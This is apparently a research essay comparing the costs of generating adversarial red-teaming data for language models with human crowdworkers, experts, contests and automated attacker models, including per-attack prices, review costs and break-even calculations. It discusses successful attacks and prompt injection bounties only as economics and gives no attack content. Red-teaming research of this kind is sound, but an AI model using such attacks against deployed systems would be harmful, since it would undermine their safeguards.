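|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, from Kiela and colleagues | About $1.00 per example, including checking | Twice the cost of an SNLI example |
| Kaushik and colleagues | About $50,000 over seven months, including pilots | About $0.33 per question |
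| Ganguli and colleagues | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations | $1.50 to $1.90 per attack, or $4.30 to $5.40 per attack that the worker considered successful |
| *IH-Challenge* | Bounties, usually $510 each, on top of base pay | Up to $83 in bounty per successful task before training and $256 after |
| Zhang and colleagues | About $20,000 for 144 hours of expert work | $139 per hour, or $52 per working attack |

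The $50,000 shows that writing may take up only a little over half of a budget. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for every five questions, or about $22,500 for 150,000 questions. A bonus of $0.15 for each of the roughly 31,000 questions that fooled a model adds about $4,700. The remaining $23,000 or so must have gone on pilots, checking and other expenses, even though other crowdworkers checked only a fifth of the questions.

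In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI added $30 to a shared bounty for each person it assigned to a target and task type. Most bounties covered 17 people and so totaled $510, which was split among those who succeeded. Each winner therefore earned more on harder tasks, and nobody gained by sharing a working attack. If OpenAI paid out every bounty, it spent $83 per successful task on the original model ($30 divided by the 36.2% success rate), $256 on the trained model and $423 on the trained model with a monitor.

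Zhang and colleagues' figure of $52 comes from dividing $20,000 by the 386 attacks that worked on at least one model. The 2025 prompt injection competition had a $40,000 prize fund and 8,648 successful attacks, which is under $5 each. Competitions look cheap because most entrants work for nothing and the prize fund leaves out what the organisers spent on running the contest.

These prices are all per failure. The trials of human-written questions suggested also keeping valid examples that the model answered correctly, and if a developer does so, p drops out of the formula. In the live test, questions cost about 28 cents each against the weaker model and 23 cents against SynQA before checking, counting those the model answered correctly. Training examples were slightly cheaper against the stronger model because fewer questions earned bonuses, but failures were almost twice as expensive.

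### What an automated attempt costs

Perez and colleagues' simplest attacker in 2022 drew an offensive reply with 3.7% of its questions, so it needed about 27 attempts per apparent failure. *AMT-X* (2026) reports that an automated attack that holds a conversation with its target costs 6.7 cents in fees to model providers. At that price, 27 attempts cost $1.81, slightly more than a crowdworker's $1.64 in the live test. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and Perez and colleagues' attacker wrote only one question per attempt, which should cost less than a conversation. The cost per apparent failure also depends on how often the attack succeeds. At a 50% success rate, a 6.7-cent attack would cost 13 cents per apparent failure.

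In *AMT-X*, the attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for 31% of the fees, and running the six target models accounted for the rest. A cheaper attacker can therefore save a developer less than a third of this bill, which has no separate entry for judging the replies. The attacker's share could be larger if it tests several drafts, as GPT-Red and the attacker in *IH-Challenge* do, because g then has to include the cost of the discarded drafts.

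Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. *AIRTBench*, which set language models to solve security challenges, reports average costs from $0.13 per run for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $6.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model. Successful runs cost between $0.002 and $6.06, while failed ones cost between about $0.10 and $133, presumably because a stuck agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. These prices are for models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, but the pattern probably still applies. A developer who budgets only for successful runs will greatly underestimate the total cost.

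Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing people and programs by success per attempt, because the cost of an attempt differs so much between them. A program may make thousands more attempts than a person and still find more failures in less time. The average contest entrant is also a poor measure of human performance, since open contests attract many beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Measuring cost per valid failure corrects for the difference in cost per attempt, but not for the beginners and repeated submissions.

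Automated attackers can also be expensive. To limit cost, Zhang and colleagues had their language-model agents search for attacks on only 25 tasks per benchmark, then tested the best attacks on the full sets of 56 and 75 tasks.

The largest expense of a specially trained attacker may be training it. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production GPT-5 models. They call it the largest documented training run for safety. They give no price, but only a few companies could pay for training on that scale. The cost also recurs, because OpenAI had been training successively stronger attackers for six months as its models improved. However, a company can use one attacker for both training and testing, and against several models.

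### Checking the results

When generation costs almost nothing, the remaining cost is review. Liu and colleagues paid crowdworkers 12 cents for each WANLI example they reviewed, and two people reviewed each one. Reviewing 118,724 examples therefore cost about $28,500, or 26 cents for each of the 107,885 kept. This is v/q, with v = $0.24 and q = 91%. SWAG, whose wrong answers also came from a language model, cost about 20 cents per question in total.

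In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), crowdworkers earned 30 to 40 cents for writing a hypothesis and about half that, 15 to 17.5 cents, for labelling an existing pair of sentences. At those rates, having two people label each machine-generated pair costs about as much as having one person write a hypothesis. Machine generation still saves money if the human-written examples also need two labels each.

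A low price per label can also be misleading if many of the labels are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and could use the work of fewer than half, so the usable answers cost $93.33 per 100. Carefully recruited local students cost more per answer, at $68.75 per 100, but less per usable answer.

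Zhao and colleagues compare human and machine prices most directly, because they estimated both for the same changes to questions about tables. They paid their graduate students $10 to $12 an hour and priced GPT-3 and Codex at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. The last two columns of the table below include an assumed 12 cents for checking each example, which is WANLI's rate for one reviewer, and count only examples that evaluators rated at least 4 out of 5.

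| Kind of change | Human, per 100 | Machine, per 100 | Human, per 100 good examples with checking | Machine, per 100 good examples with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column name replaced by a synonym | $60 | $1.50 | $75 | $15 |
| Column name abbreviated | $60 | $1.50 | $80 | $16 |
| Question reworded, key words only | $80 | $1.50 | $96 | $15 |
| Question reworded, whole sentence | $80 | $1.50 | $98 | $15 |
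| Column split into several | $100 | $6.00 | $124 | $28 |
| Column removed | $60 | $6.00 | $79 | $26 |
| Column added | $30 | $8.50 | $46 | $29 |

Before human review, human-written examples cost 40 times as much as model-generated ones for synonyms and 3.5 times as much for added columns. With review included, they cost about 5 and 1.6 times as much. Review accounts for most of the cost of model-generated examples in the last column, and almost all of it for the simplest changes. These figures set p to 1 because the model-generated examples did not have to fool a model. Requiring that would raise their cost, since failed attempts would also have to be paid for.

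The cost of checking each valid example also rises as models improve, whoever writes the examples. In the earlier example with 2% wrong labels, two reviews at 12 cents each cost 29 cents per valid example when the model makes real errors on 10% of examples, and 72 cents when it makes them on 1%. Using a program to verify success, as in *IH-Challenge*, avoids most of this cost, but works only for tasks where code can detect a failure.

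### When a machine pays for itself

If a machine costs more to set up but less per example, it becomes the cheaper source after

N = extra set-up cost / (human cost per valid example − machine cost per valid example)

As an illustration, suppose crowdworkers cost $2.77 per valid example against SynQA, before review. If each apparent failure gets two reviews at 12 cents each and 90% prove valid, the cost rises to $3.04. Suppose machine generation costs 6.7 cents per attempt, with the same reviews, and 70% of its apparent failures are valid. A valid example then costs $0.82 if the machine fools the target 20% of the time, and $2.93 if it does so 3.7% of the time. The experts' cost is $51.81 per working attack, with no added checking cost because a program confirmed their successes. The set-up costs are invented.

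| Extra set-up cost | Break-even against crowdworkers, machine succeeds 20% of the time | Break-even against crowdworkers, machine succeeds 3.7% of the time | Break-even against experts, machine succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2,250 examples | 45,600 | 98 |
| $50,000 | 22,500 | 456,000 | 980 |
| $5 million | 2.25 million | 45.6 million | 98,000 |

The set-up cost and the success rate matter far more than the price of an attempt. Prompting an existing model pays off quickly if its attacks succeed reasonably often. An attacker that costs millions of dollars to train makes sense only for a developer who will use a huge number of its attacks, or who needs attacks that would otherwise require experts. The last column probably makes the machine look better than it is, because a program that fools an easy target a fifth of the time may rarely fool the models the experts faced.

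The calculation also assumes that every valid example is equally useful. If only one in ten of the machine's valid examples teaches the model something new, while all the human ones do, the machine's cost per useful example at a 20% success rate is $8.20, and it never breaks even with the crowdworkers. No study has measured the fraction of machine examples that are useful, but there is some reason to expect it to be well below one, because trained attackers tend to produce a narrower range of examples. I would not put much weight on any break-even figure that leaves this fraction out.

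### Falling model prices

The price of using a language model of a given ability has been falling quickly. That makes attempts cheaper, but not human checking.

In the illustration above, the machine cost of $0.82 consists of 48 cents for attempts and 34 cents for checking. If model prices fell tenfold, the cost of attempts would drop to about 5 cents and the total to 39 cents. A second tenfold fall would save only another 4 cents.

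Even the first saving may be only partial. Prices fall for a fixed level of ability, but a stronger target may require a stronger attacker, which may cost as much as last year's did. The target is also usually the developer's newest model rather than an older one whose price has dropped, and the targets accounted for most of the fees in *AMT-X*.

Expert labour has no similar trend. Models get cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, but an expert's hourly rate depends on what else that person could earn. Experts also tend to need more hours for each success as targets improve. Better software can help them get through more attempts, but they still have to recognise unfamiliar kinds of failure and decide whether dangerous answers are accurate. Language models may take over more of this work, and v would then fall too if their judgements are good enough.

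### What the accounts leave out

These budgets rarely include researchers' time. The $50,000 study took seven months, and in *IH-Challenge* the researchers reviewed the machine-written grading programs by hand. A researcher's monthly salary could easily exceed the fees for tens of thousands of automated attacks.

Many machine-written sets also depend on human data that someone else has already paid for. SynQA's synthetic questions came "at no additional annotation cost", but the generator was trained on 30,000 human-written adversarial questions. If each of those cost about as much as an Adversarial NLI example, the total was about $30,000, or about 10 cents for each of SynQA's 314,811 synthetic questions. Developers can reasonably ignore this cost only if they already own such a dataset.

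Wrong judgements can make each real failure cost several times more than it appears to. Chouldechova and colleagues note that developers now routinely use language models both to write attacks and to decide whether they worked. In the discussion of Perez and colleagues' experiment, two invented judges each flagged between 18,000 and 19,000 of 500,000 replies. At 6.7 cents per attempt, the run would cost $33,500, and the apparent cost would be about $1.80 per failure with either judge. But the less accurate judge found only 4,000 real failures, at $8.40 each, while the better one found 16,000, at $2.10 each.

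Fees to model providers are an imperfect measure of cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* notes that a price is not the same as the resources a model uses, and that running the models on a university's own cluster would have cost more than the researchers paid in fees.

Writing attacks can also distress the writers. Before recruiting crowdworkers for Anthropic's 2022 collection, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed specialists in online safety. They then warned participants about upsetting content and let them choose topics within their tolerance. Surveys and informal feedback suggested that people enjoyed the task and felt no significant negative emotions. These responses may understate distress, because people who disliked the work were free to stop and may have been less likely to answer.

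Tedium is a milder problem. Romero Diaz and colleagues grew tired of unproductive sessions and sometimes submitted questions without fully discussing them. They recommended working in pairs, partly because it was more fun and might reduce the risk of burnout, which is a reason to pay more per example. With an attacker model, people don't have to write the examples, but anyone checking its successful attacks still has to read them.
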